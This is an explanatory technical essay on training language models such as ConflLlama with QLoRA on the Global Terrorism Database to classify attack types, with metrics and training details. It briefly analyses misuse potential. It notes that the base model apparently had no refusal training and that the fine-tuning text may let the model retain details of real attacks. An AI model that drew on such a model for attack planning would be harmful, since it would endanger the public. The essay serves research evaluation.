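# Fine-tuning language models on the Global Terrorism Database: what it gains in classifying attacks and whether it could help plan them

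## The Global Terrorism Database and the language models trained on it

The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) records more than 200,000 terrorist attacks worldwide since 1970. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, built and maintains it. Each record lists details of one attack, such as its date, place, weapon and number of people killed, and most records from 1998 onwards also describe the attack in a few sentences. Political scientists have used these records to train language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to sort attacks by type. ConflLlama (Meher and Brandt, 2025) is the best-known of these models that can also write text.

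Sorting attacks by type is slow and repetitive, and researchers would like software to do some of it. But a model trained on a great many descriptions of attacks might also help somebody plan one. Both the improvement in classification and the possible danger depend on what the database contains and how training changes a model.

### Where the records came from

The GTD began as a commercial product. From 1970 to 1997, staff at the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security agency, recorded on index cards every terrorist attack they found in wire services, government reports and major newspapers, so that the agency's clients could judge the risk of doing business in a given country. Most of the staff were retired Air Force personnel. The University of Maryland obtained the collection in 2001 and finished digitising it in December 2005, according to START's *About GTD* page.

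Pinkerton lost the cards for 1993 in an office move. START later tried to rebuild the year from news archives but found sources for only about 15% of the attacks it estimated had taken place. It left 1993 out of the main file so that users would not mistake the missing records for a drop in attacks. Country totals for 1993 survive in an older Pinkerton report.

The cards were valuable because they included domestic attacks. Earlier databases covered only international terrorism, where attackers from one country strike people or property of another. *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database* (LaFree and Dugan, 2007) describes this as one of the field's main defects, since domestic attacks are far more numerous. The standard academic database of this kind, ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events), starts in 1968 and leaves out attacks such as one by a Peruvian group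 on a Peruvian town hall. Several organisations collected the GTD's data in turn after 1997, and START warns that these changeovers caused some of the rises and falls in the GTD's totals.

### Coverage and access in late 2026

The published series stops at the end of 2020. Collection had already stopped for several months that year for lack of funding, until short-term agreements with the German and British foreign ministries allowed START to resume. Funding ran out again before the 2021 data were complete, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In August 2026, START's *End User License Agreement with the University of Maryland* still required users to cite the 1970–2020 file from 2022, and START's site listed the whole GTD team as "alumni".

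START's wider finances got much worse in 2025. Its acting director, Amy Pate, wrote in the *Letter from the Director* that cancelled grants had cost START about 40% of its annual budget since mid-March, and that it was now considering subscriptions, though it had never put its data behind a paywall. Silverman (2025) reported in The Washington Post that the Trump administration had stopped funding START's database of terrorism, hate crimes and school shootings inside the United States. By June 2026 START was selling its US data to academics. The GTD itself remained open to non-commercial researchers, who get the file through a download form.

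Any model trained on the GTD has learned from attacks that are now at least six years old, and the "new" events researchers test it on also date from before 2021. Some users have moved to other sources. The Global Terrorism Index, a yearly ranking of countries, used to take its figures from the GTD, according to an article in Diplomatic Courier. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* uses TerrorismTracker, a database from the company Dragonfly.

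Two academic alternatives are also still growing. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) covers battles, riots and protests as well as attacks on civilians, and its staff update it weekly. UCDP, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, publishes a dataset of individual violent events whose 2026 version runs from 1989 to the end of 2025. Neither can directly replace the GTD, because ACLED covers much more than terrorism, UCDP counts only events in which somebody died, and both include violence by states, which the GTD excludes. START cautions against comparing GTD counts directly with those from other sources.

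### What counts as an attack

Under START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), terrorism is illegal force, actual or threatened, that a non-state actor uses to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. Coders apply this as a checklist. An incident must be intentional, it must involve violence or an immediate threat of violence (damage to property is enough), and the perpetrators must not be acting as a state. It must then meet at least two of these criteria:

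- the act aims at a political, economic, religious or social goal, and not merely at profit;
- there is evidence that the perpetrators meant to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims;
- the act falls outside what international humanitarian law permits in war, for example because it targets non-combatants.

START chose to include incidents broadly and let users filter them. The database records separately whether an incident meets each criterion, so researchers can apply a stricter definition. Coders also use a separate field to mark doubt when an incident might be insurgency, ordinary crime or a fight between groups.

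The database includes a plot only if someone tried to carry it out. The attackers must have been "out the door", in the codebook's phrase, so buying supplies or scouting a target is not enough. Coders include a bomb that failed to go off but mark it as unsuccessful. The database therefore records attempts that became public and leaves out most of the preparation behind them.

The codebook also defines where one incident ends and another begins. Four truck bombs that explode at nearly the same time in different parts of a city count as four incidents. If hijackers divert a plane and then shoot two policemen at the airport where it lands, that counts as one incident, because the hijacking is still going on. Cases like the hijacking are why a single record sometimes needs more than one attack type.

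### What one record holds

Every incident has at least 45 variables and recent ones have more than 120, though many are empty for any given attack. The main variables cover date, place, attack type, target type, weapon type, perpetrator, and numbers killed and injured. Some are deliberately coarse. For example, coordinates never mark the exact site, only the centre of the city or, if the city is large, of the neighbourhood.

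The most important field for language models is the summary, a short account of who did what, when, where and, if known, why. Summaries are systematically available only for attacks after 1997. Most earlier records contain codes but no prose, so the first 28 years of the series offer little text for training a language model.

Here is an invented summary of the usual kind:

> 03/14/2009: Gunmen fired on the district council office in Norvale, wounding a guard, and drove away with two clerks. A caller demanded that the council cancel a land sale. The clerks were released unharmed three days later. No group claimed responsibility.

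A coder would turn it into something like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event ID | 200903140001 (the date, then a running number for that day) |
| City | Norvale |
| Lasted more than 24 hours | Yes; resolved 17 March 2009 |
| Criteria met | All three |
| Attack type 1 | Hostage taking (kidnapping) |
| Attack type 2 | Armed assault |
| Target type | Government |
| Weapon type | Firearms |
| Perpetrator | Unknown |
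| Killed / injured | 0 / 1 |
| Successful | Yes |

START ranks the nine attack types in a fixed hierarchy. When an attack involves a sequence of acts, the coder enters up to three types in the order of that ranking, regardless of the order in which they happened. For example, if a shooting is followed by a kidnapping, the kidnapping is entered first.

### The nine attack types

The table below lists the types in the order of START's hierarchy. The counts come from *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026), which divided the database into 170,623 events from before 2017 for training a model and 37,709 events from 2017 onwards for testing it.

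| Attack type | Main purpose of the act | Labels before 2017 | Labels from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination | Kill one or more specific, prominent people | 18,575 | 2,990 |
| Hijacking | Take control of a vehicle such as a plane, boat or bus | 613 | 154 |
| Hostage taking (kidnapping) | Seize people and hold them somewhere else | 10,789 | 3,523 |
| Hostage taking (barricade incident) | Seize people and hold them on the spot | 948 | 233 |
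| Bombing/explosion | Cause damage mainly through a blast | 83,710 | 14,578 |
| Armed assault | Harm people directly with a firearm, blade or incendiary | 43,425 | 10,365 |
| Unarmed assault | Harm people directly by any other means | 938 | 309 |
| Facility/infrastructure attack | Damage a building, railway or other object without explosives | 11,111 | 4,176 |
| Unknown | Not clear from the available information | 6,485 | 4,328 |

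Some of the attack categories have boundaries that an outsider would not expect. "Unarmed assault" includes attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If a bomb kills a government minister whom the attackers had singled out, the database classifies the attack as an assassination, because assassination ranks above bombing. A classifier therefore cannot always rely on keywords such as "bomb". It may also need to know whether the victim was prominent and was the intended target, which a three-sentence summary may leave out.

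The counts are also very uneven. Among events from 2017 onwards, bombings and armed assaults make up 61% of labels, while hijackings, barricade incidents and unarmed assaults together make up 1.7%. A program that never predicted "hijacking" would lose little overall accuracy, but it would be useless to someone who studies hijackings.

Few events have more than one label. Meher's figures for the later period add up to 40,656 labels on 37,709 events, so at most about 8% of those events have more than one. For the earlier period, the maximum is about 3.5%.

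### Event coding and why researchers want to automate it

Event coding means turning a written report into fixed fields. Political scientists depend on it because newspapers do not publish the thousands of comparable records needed to answer questions such as whether kidnappings become more common after an army offensive.

People did all of this by hand at first, and in 2020 they still did for much of the GTD. The work is expensive. START's researchers looked through 8,000 to 16,000 articles a month to find attacks worth coding, even after software had discarded most of a far larger pool. The GTD's own history is probably the best argument for automation, since a database that needs a paid team every month can't continue once its grant ends.

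The first automatic systems, from around the early 1990s, used dictionaries. Researchers compiled long lists of actors ("police", "rebels", the names of armed groups) and verb phrases ("opened fire on", "held talks with"), each with a code. The program looked for an actor, a verb and a second actor in a sentence and recorded their codes. Such systems are fast, and anyone can check why they gave a particular answer, but they are brittle. If a minister "attacked" the opposition's budget, the program may record a violent event, and it misses a new armed group until somebody adds its name. Meher and Brandt describe their own work as an alternative to both manual coding and such rigid rules.

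### Language models in plain terms

A language model is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training repeatedly makes small changes to these numbers to bring the program's output closer to the desired answer.

In *pretraining*, developers hide a word in ordinary text, or cut a passage off, and train the model to predict what is missing. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. For the GTD, each example is a description of an attack paired with the attack types that START's coders gave it.

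Two designs matter here. An *encoder model* takes in a text and outputs scores. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the ancestor of most of them. To label attacks, a researcher adds a final layer that produces nine scores, one per attack type, and converts each score *z* into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the Norvale summary scores 2.0 for kidnapping, 0.4 for armed assault and −3.0 for hijacking, the sigmoid turns these scores into 0.88, 0.60 and 0.05. With Meher's cut-off of 0.5, the event receives the first two labels. In this *multi-label classification*, each type gets its own yes-or-no decision, so an event can have more than one label. Softmax, the more common method, makes the nine numbers add up to 1 and suits tasks with exactly one right answer.

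A *generative model*, such as a chatbot or one of Meta's Llama models, writes text one token at a time. When asked for the attack type, it writes out words such as "Kidnapping, Armed Assault", and a second program has to match them to START's categories. It can also write something that is not on the list. This difference also matters for misuse, because a generative model can still write about other subjects after fine-tuning, while an encoder fitted with a nine-way classifier returns only nine numbers for any input.

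Fine-tuning is optional. In *zero-shot* use, a researcher gives a general model the instructions and the text, without training it on the task or including worked examples in the prompt. This takes the least effort and expertise, and it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

Llama is also an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download its weights, run it on their own machine and alter it. Academic fine-tuning relies heavily on such models because a researcher can keep a fixed copy and rerun the same analysis years later.

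### ConfliBERT, ConflLlama and Confli-mBERT

Three models come up throughout the research on the GTD. ConfliBERT (2022) is a small encoder model pretrained on text about political conflict and violence. Researchers fine-tune it for particular tasks, such as labelling attacks. ConflLlama (2025) is a generative Llama model with 8 billion parameters that Meher and Brandt fine-tuned on the GTD using QLoRA, a memory-saving method. Confli-mBERT (2026) is Meher's fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder with 149 million parameters.

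The models have similar names but rest on different assumptions about where skill at this task comes from. ConfliBERT rests on the assumption that pretraining on a lot of conflict reporting should help a model represent terms like "insurgent" or "barricade incident" better than pretraining on Wikipedia. This is the most expensive approach, because someone has to assemble the texts and pay for the computing. Confli-mBERT rests on the assumption that a good general model fine-tuned on the GTD's labels is enough. Meher's reason is that general models have improved so much. BERT's developers trained it on about 3.3 billion tokens and ModernBERT's on 2 trillion, roughly six hundred times as many, and a collection that size is bound to include a great deal of news about wars and bombings anyway. ConflLlama is also fine-tuned on labelled attacks, which costs less than pretraining, but it starts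 from a much larger model that writes its answers.

Meher's argument is plausible but not conclusive. A model's pretraining text may contain the word "hijacking" many thousands of times, but the model still has only 613 labelled hijackings from which to learn how START's coders use the category. He therefore tested Confli-mBERT and ConfliBERT on the same held-out events, using the same nine categories and measures.

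Other researchers have applied the approach to other databases. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) introduced AfroConfliBERT, a version of ConfliBERT with further fine-tuning, and AfroConfliLLAMA, a fine-tuned Llama, both trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The aim was to test whether such training reduces the biases that general models show when they label events in Nigeria and Cameroon.

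## How ConflLlama is fine-tuned with QLoRA

ConflLlama has 8.03 billion weights, and adjusting all of them would take far more memory than running the model does. For each weight, training software normally also stores a gradient (which way to change the weight, and how strongly) and two running averages of past gradients. The weight and gradient take 2 bytes each and the averages take 4 bytes each, so training would need 12 bytes per weight, or about 96 GB in total. Meher and Brandt trained on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with only 40 GB of memory.

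QLoRA gets around this by combining two ideas. The first is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called the *adapter*. Their abstract gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, so running a separately fine-tuned copy for every task would be prohibitively expensive. The second is quantisation, the "Q", which Tim Dettmers and colleagues added in *QLoRA* (2023). It keeps the original weights in memory in a compressed 4-bit form while the adapter trains. With this method, Meher and Brandt's training run took about an hour.

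### From database records to training text

Meher and Brandt split the GTD by date, using the 171,514 events before 1 January 2017 for training and the 38,192 later ones for testing. If a record lacked a month or day, they filled in a 1.

A split by date imitates the real job, as Meher explains in his later work on Confli-mBERT: researchers want to code attacks that have just happened, using a model trained on older ones. It also avoids a leak. The GTD counts simultaneous bombings as separate incidents, probably with very similar summaries, and a random split could put some of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. The date split can't rule out every leak, though. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, after pretraining it on what Unsloth's *Tutorial* puts at 15 trillion tokens, and some of that text may well have been news about attacks from 2017 to 2020. (Unsloth makes the fine-tuning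 software that Meher and Brandt used.)

The two event counts add up to 209,706, exactly the number of incidents in the whole database through 2020, according to the documentation of *terrorism*, a summary dataset for the statistics language R. But Meher and Brandt also removed every event without a summary, and most records from before 1998 have none. So 171,514 is probably the count before they removed those events, and the number of usable training examples must have been a good deal lower. Their model card, the description published alongside the model, does not include that number.

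To make the labels, Meher and Brandt joined each event's attack types (up to three) into one line, separated by vertical bars. The label for the invented Norvale kidnapping would be "Hostage Taking (Kidnapping) | Armed Assault".

A generative model trains on continuous text, so Meher and Brandt then turned each event into a single passage. The passage contains, in order, a fixed sentence announcing details about terrorist events, a heading for the event details, the summary, a heading for the attack types, and the label line. It includes no other fields from the record, so the model gets information about the weapon, target or casualties only if the summary mentions it. Meher and Brandt capped each passage at 1,024 tokens, which a summary of a few sentences will rarely reach.

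### Storing the base model in 4 bits

Developers usually distribute a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. At 2 bytes each, 8.03 billion weights take up about 16 GB. Stored in 4 bits, each weight takes up half a byte, so the total falls to about 4 GB.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round. It takes a small block of weights, stores one ordinary number as the block's scale, and records each weight as a small code relative to that scale. Here is a simplified example with evenly spaced codes from −7 to 7 and a scale of 0.10:

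| Original weight | Stored code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.21 | 2 | 0.20 |

QLoRA spaces its 16 values unevenly, with more of them near zero, because most of a model's weights lie there. When the model runs, the software converts each block back to 16-bit numbers just before using it. The rounding errors remain, and Unsloth estimates that they reduce accuracy by 1–2%.

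The compressed model Meher and Brandt started from, which danielhanchen uploaded as *llama-3-8b-bnb-4bit*, takes up 5.7 GB rather than 4 GB, probably because some weights stay at 16 bits. These would be the weights in the two matrices that translate between Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and the model's internal numbers. Together the matrices hold about 1.05 billion weights, or 2.1 GB at 16 bits. The other 6.98 billion weights take 3.5 GB at 4 bits, which brings the total to 5.6 GB. The block scales plausibly account for the remaining 0.1 GB.

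### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Each matrix *W* takes in a list of numbers *x* and produces a new list, *Wx*. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of *W*. LoRA keeps *W* frozen and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices, *A* and *B*:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and *B* has *m* rows and *r* columns. Their product *BA* is the same size as *W*, so the two can be added. Meher and Brandt set the rank, *r*, to 8.

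The rank limits what the correction can do. *A* first condenses the input, at least 4,096 numbers in this model, into 8. *B* then expands those 8 numbers to the size of the output. So the adapter can respond to only eight features of a given matrix's input, though training determines which eight. This is a severe restriction if the model has to learn a lot that is new, but it matters much less if the model already represents the difference between a kidnapping and a bombing and mainly has to learn START's names for them.

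The factor α/r scales the correction. Meher and Brandt chose an α of 16, so the factor is 16/8 = 2. This matches Unsloth's advice to set α to the rank or twice the rank.

FinLoRA's guide *Vanilla LoRA* explains that training begins with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. The product *BA* is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original. If both matrices began at zero, their gradients would also be zero and neither would change. At each step, the software runs the text through the frozen weights and the adapter, measures the error, and adjusts only *A* and *B*.

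John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. They also got better results when they adapted all of a model's layers rather than only the attention matrices. Meher and Brandt adapted all the layers and used little data, so the low rank probably did not limit ConflLlama's performance.

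### Counting the trained weights

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer has seven matrices that receive an adapter. Four belong to attention, which combines information from different words in the text. The other three form the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. A rank-8 adapter for an *m* × *n* matrix has 8 × (*m* + *n*) trained weights. The table's dimensions come from a Hugging Face configuration file for a Llama model of this size.

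| Matrix | Size (*m* × *n*) | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Attention: key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 40,960 |
| Attention: value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 40,960 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Feed-forward: gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 147,456 |
| Feed-forward: up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 147,456 |
| Feed-forward: down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 147,456 |
| One layer | | 655,360 |
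| All 32 layers | | 20,971,520 |

The adapter has about 21 million weights, or 0.26% of the model's 8.03 billion. A query matrix, for example, has 16.8 million entries, and the adapter adjusts it with 65,536 weights.

Confli-mBERT is a far smaller model than ConflLlama, but ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 149 million of its weights. Fine-tuning ConflLlama with QLoRA meant adjusting only about a seventh as many numbers.

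### Memory in practice

The adapter adds little to the memory needed. Its 21 million trained weights take up about 0.34 GB, even at a generous 16 bytes each to cover the weight, its gradient and the running averages.

Training also has to keep the intermediate results of each calculation in memory. To reduce the memory this takes, Meher and Brandt processed one event at a time and limited the length of its text. They also used gradient checkpointing, which discards many intermediate results and recomputes them when they are needed, though this makes training slower.

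The ConflLlama logs show about 5.8 GB of GPU memory allocated and 7.1 GB reserved. Allocated memory is what the model and its calculations occupied, and nearly all of it must be the 5.7 GB base model. Reserved memory is everything the software had claimed from the GPU, including some it wasn't using.

In the later version of their model card, Meher and Brandt describe this as a memory footprint under 6 GB, within reach of consumer hardware. They are right about consumer hardware, since many gaming computers have GPUs with 8 GB or more. But the 6 GB figure is a bit optimistic because it leaves out reserved memory. Software tends to reserve more memory when plenty is free, as it was on the 40 GB A100, so a 6 GB card might still be enough, though this run doesn't show whether it would be.

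### How many attacks the model saw

The training run was short. The model card lists these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Events processed at once | 1 |
| Events per update | 8 |
| Updates (steps) | 1,000 |
| Time per step | About 3.5 seconds |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 |
| Rank / α | 8 / 16 |

The software processed one event at a time but summed the gradients from eight events before updating the weights, a technique called gradient accumulation. The effective batch size was therefore 8, so 1,000 steps covered 8,000 events, or 4.7% of the 171,514 events in the training period. Many of those events had no summary and were unusable, so training covered a larger share of the usable ones. If 100,000 events had summaries, for example, the share would be 8%.

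This calculation assumes one event per training sequence. Some software can pack several short texts into one sequence, which would raise the total. The model card doesn't mention packing, so 8,000 is the best estimate.

This is very little training by ordinary standards. Unsloth recommends one to three full passes over a dataset. At 8 events per step, one pass over 171,514 events would have taken about 21,400 steps and nearly 21 hours. Meher trained Confli-mBERT for five passes over 170,623 events, which took about four hours on a single A100. That is about 853,000 examples, counting repeats, more than a hundred times as many as were used to train ConflLlama.

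The short training run matters most for rare attack types. Going by Meher's label counts, a random sample of 8,000 events should include about 29 hijackings, 44 barricade incidents and 44 unarmed assaults. When ConflLlama misclassifies a hijacking, the cause may be too few training examples rather than the model's design. A longer run on the same data would be an easy way to find out.

### What the loss covered

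The *loss* is the error that training tries to reduce. For a generative model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so it is higher when the text surprises the model more. In Meher and Brandt's logs, it fell from 1.95 to 0.8843, mostly early in training. This means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 14% to 41%.

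The logs show no sign that the run went wrong. The size of the gradients stayed steady throughout. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, rose at the start and then declined, as Meher and Brandt intended. It peaked at about 0.00015 in the logs, below the listed 0.0002.

The meaning of the falling loss depends on which tokens it covered. The loss can count errors on the whole passage, so that the model also learns to predict the event summary word by word, or only on the label line. Meher and Brandt don't state which they used, but there are two reasons to think they counted the whole passage.

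The weaker reason is that Meher and Brandt's list of settings doesn't include the extra command needed to train only on the answer in Unsloth. That command appears in an example that Databricks published for another Llama model.

The size of the loss is better evidence that it was averaged over the summaries as well as the labels. On Meher's label counts, a model that predicted labels only from how common each attack type is, without using the summary, would have a loss of about 1.5 per complete label. But a label like "Bombing/Explosion" is several tokens long, and after the first token or two the rest are almost certain, so the average loss per token would be about 0.4 at most. A model that had learned to classify would have a lower loss still. ConflLlama finished at 0.88, more than twice as high, which makes sense only if the average included the words of the summaries, which are much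 harder to predict.

So the model almost certainly trained on the descriptions of attacks as well as their labels, and the descriptions made up most of the text. The Norvale summary, for example, has 41 words, and its label line has five. Much of the drop in loss probably came from learning how GTD summaries usually read, with a date at the start and a sentence about who claimed responsibility at the end. The loss curve is therefore poor evidence of how well the model had learned to classify, and its flattening was not a good reason to stop training. Because the training text included the descriptions, the adapter could also have stored some details of particular attacks, which bears on whether the model could be misused.

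### From generated text to labels

To classify a new event, a researcher gives the model the same passage with the label line left blank. The model then writes until it produces an end-of-text token. A settings file for a related model, published under Meher's account, shreyasmeher, shows this setup. Another program can split the answer at the vertical bars and compare each part with the nine GTD categories.

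That last step can fail. In an example on the model card, gunmen hold people inside a bank for several hours, and the output is "Armed Assault | Hostage Taking". The GTD splits hostage taking into kidnappings and barricade incidents, so a strict matching program would reject this answer, and a more lenient one would have to guess which category was meant. Meher and Brandt don't describe how they handled such cases, though the rule could affect the scores for both hostage categories.

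The same summary could also get different labels on different runs, because generative models usually choose each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. The card's online demonstration uses 0.7. If the model gives "armed assault" a probability of 60% and "assassination" 40%, at a temperature of 0.7 it would still answer "assassination" about 36% of the time. That variation is tolerable in a chatbot, but anyone coding events for a dataset should set the temperature to zero.

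An encoder like Confli-mBERT avoids both problems because it always returns nine scores. A researcher can also miss fewer hijackings by lowering the cut-off for that category alone. With ConflLlama, that would require extracting the probabilities behind the written answer.

### The Q4, Q8 and BF16 releases

After training, a developer can add the adapter's correction to the original weights and save the result as one ordinary model. Meher and Brandt released ConflLlama as complete models of this kind, in three sizes. Their download page lists the files:

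| Release | File size | Average bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16.1 GB | 16.0 |
| Q8 | 8.54 GB | 8.5 |
| Q4 | 4.92 GB | 4.9 |

BF16 is a standard 16-bit number format. Q8 and Q4 are compressed copies of the model for computers with less memory. They average slightly more than 8 and 4 bits per weight because the files also contain block scales, and Q4 also stores some of the more sensitive matrices at about 6 bits.

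This compression is separate from the 4-bit storage used during training. Training adjusts the adapter while the base model's weights are already rounded, so the adapter can partly compensate for the rounding errors. The Q4 release rounds the finished model, including the adapter, with no further training to correct the new errors. Q4 classifies attacks less accurately than Q8, particularly on scores that weight every attack type equally. Published scores for "ConflLlama" can therefore depend on which file a researcher used.

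### Which Llama model, and whether it had safety training

Meher and Brandt's descriptions of the base model conflict. The earlier model card describes ConflLlama as a fine-tuned "LLaMA-3 8B". The later version, which accompanies their published article, names Llama 3.1 8B, a successor that Meta released three months after Llama 3. But both versions list the same starting file, a build of Llama 3, as does the page for *ConflLlama-early-2005*, the related model from Meher's account. The base model was more likely Llama 3, since a file name in a list of settings is harder to get wrong than a version number in a description.

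The two versions have the same dimensions, so the adapter has 21 million weights either way. The discrepancy matters more for measuring the effect of fine-tuning, because Meher and Brandt compare ConflLlama with a "Base Llama-3.1" that was not fine-tuned. If that name is accurate and ConflLlama was built on Llama 3, the comparison also includes the difference between the two base models. That difference is probably small next to the gain they report, but a replication should use the same base for both.

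For safety, the distinction between plain and "Instruct" versions matters more. A plain model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives. Meta trains its Instruct versions further to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. Unsloth offers the Instruct version as a separate file, *llama-3-8b-Instruct-bnb-4bit*, but Meher and Brandt used the plain one. That was a reasonable choice for classification, because every passage has the same layout and the model only has to complete it.

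ConflLlama therefore probably started without any trained refusals. If so, fine-tuning on the GTD had none to weaken. It did not add any either, since the training passages contained no requests that the model could learn to refuse.

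## What fine-tuning gains in classifying attacks

Fine-tuning made Llama much better at classifying attacks. Meher and Brandt found that, on events from 2017 to 2020, the untuned model gave exactly the right set of attack types 32% of the time, while the fine-tuned version, ConflLlama, did so 72% of the time. The 32% is a weak baseline, though, since a program that answered "bombing" for every event would have scored about the same. Some of the published scores also seem to measure something other than what their names suggest.

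### How the scores work

Suppose there are only three attack types, and a model labels these five events:

| Event | START's labels | Model's labels | Wrong decisions (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bombing | Bombing | 0 |
| 2 | Bombing | Bombing | 0 |
| 3 | Bombing | Armed assault | 2 |
| 4 | Armed assault | Armed assault | 0 |
| 5 | Armed assault, kidnapping | Armed assault | 1 |

*Precision* is the share of a model's labels of a given type that are correct. The model used "armed assault" three times and was right twice, so its precision for that type is 0.67. *Recall* is the share of real cases of a type that the model finds. It found both armed assaults, so its recall is 1. For bombings, precision is 1 because the model never used the label wrongly, and recall is 0.67 because it missed one of the three.

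*F1* combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number. It can also be written in terms of correct uses of a label (*TP*, true positives), wrong uses (*FP*, false positives) and missed cases (*FN*, false negatives):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In the example, F1 is 0.80 for bombing, 0.80 for armed assault and 0 for kidnapping.

There are two common ways to average these scores. *Macro F1* counts every type equally, which gives 0.53 here. *Weighted F1* counts each type in proportion to how often it occurs, which gives 0.67, because the missed kidnapping is only one of six true labels. In the GTD test data, hijackings get a ninth of the weight in macro F1 but only 0.4% in weighted F1. The manual page *Metrics and scoring* for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, lists the two as separate options, so a paper that reports only "F1" without naming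 the average leaves out important information.

*Subset accuracy* is the share of events for which the model gets every label right. Here it is three out of five, or 0.60. A more lenient version, *partial match*, gives event 5 half credit. *Hamming loss* is the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. The model made 15 decisions (five events times three types) and got three wrong, for a loss of 0.20.

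*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks events. For a given attack type, it is the probability that a random event of that type gets a higher score than a random event of any other type. Suppose event 5 is the only kidnapping, and the model gives it a kidnapping score of 0.40 and the other four events 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. Event 5 outranks three of the four, so the AUC is 0.75, but the F1 is 0 because no score reaches the cut-off of 0.5. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

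### The gain over untuned Llama

The first two columns of results below come from Meher and Brandt. The last column, derived from Meher's label counts for the test period, shows what a program would score by always answering "bombing".

| Measure | Untuned Llama 3.1 | ConflLlama | Always "bombing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (macro average) | 0.575 | 0.791 | 0.500 |
| Subset accuracy | 0.320 | 0.724 | 0.31–0.39 |
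| Partial match | 0.356 | 0.738 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.052 | 0.149 |
| F1 for bombings | 0.549 | 0.908 | 0.558 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.369 | 0.758 | About 0.2 |

ConflLlama is far ahead on every row. It still gets at least one label wrong on about 10,400 of the 37,709 test events.

The headline claim on the model card is a "37.6% improvement over the base model", in a sentence that mentions both AUC and weighted F1. That figure is the relative rise in AUC alone, from 0.575 for untuned Llama to 0.791 for ConflLlama. Weighted F1 roughly doubled. A percentage rise in AUC doesn't mean much, because guessing scores 0.5 rather than zero. Untuned Llama scored 0.075 above guessing and ConflLlama scored 0.291 above it, so one could just as fairly call the improvement nearly fourfold.

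The AUC of 0.791 may understate how well ConflLlama can rank events, because the model writes labels instead of giving scores. If a researcher counts each written label as 1 and every other label as 0, the AUC for an attack type is the average of the share of real cases the model found and the share of other events it correctly did not assign to that type. If the 0.791 was calculated this way, ConflLlama finds roughly 60% of the events of an average type, which fits its F1 scores. An AUC calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each label would probably be higher.

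Meher and Brandt almost certainly calculated subset accuracy and Hamming loss, the scores for whole sets of labels, over eight attack types and treated "unknown" as no label. They put the true number of labels per event at 0.963, but every GTD event has at least one attack type, counting "unknown", so the average can't be below 1. Leaving out "unknown" gives their figure: Meher's 40,656 labels minus 4,328 unknowns, divided by 37,709 events, is 0.963. The Hamming loss for "always bombing" in the table uses the same eight types. With all nine, it would be 0.145.

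### How weak the baseline is

Bombings make up 14,578 of the 37,709 test events, or 38.7%. A program that labels every event a bombing would have a precision of 0.387 and a recall of 1 for that type, giving an F1 of 0.558. Untuned Llama's F1 for bombings was slightly lower, at 0.549, even though summaries of bombings tend to contain obvious words like "bomb" and "exploded".

The exact subset accuracy of the constant answer depends on how many bombings also have a second label, so the table gives a range. That accuracy would fall below Llama's 0.320 only if at least 85% of the events with several labels were bombings.

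Untuned Llama looks even worse on Hamming loss, the share of label decisions that are wrong. Most attack types don't apply to most events, so a program that never assigned any label would have a loss of about 0.120, lower than untuned Llama's 0.148. The drop from 0.148 to ConflLlama's 0.052 therefore overstates the improvement, though 0.052 is still a real improvement on both.

Untuned Llama scored better on AUC and weighted F1 than always giving the same answer would, so it had some idea of which events belonged in which category. Its main weaknesses were probably that it didn't know START's rules and often gave answers outside the list of categories. Fine-tuning fixes both problems, and it is hard to tell from these results how much of the gain came from fixing each.

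Meher later tested Llama 3.1 again, with a prompt that listed all nine types, on a sample of 2,000 test events. It got 31% exactly right, which he describes as only marginally better than always predicting the most common class. He also acknowledges that careful prompting and worked examples would probably help general models. (His main text says the prompt contained no examples, while the appendix prints five, so it isn't clear which kind of test this was.)

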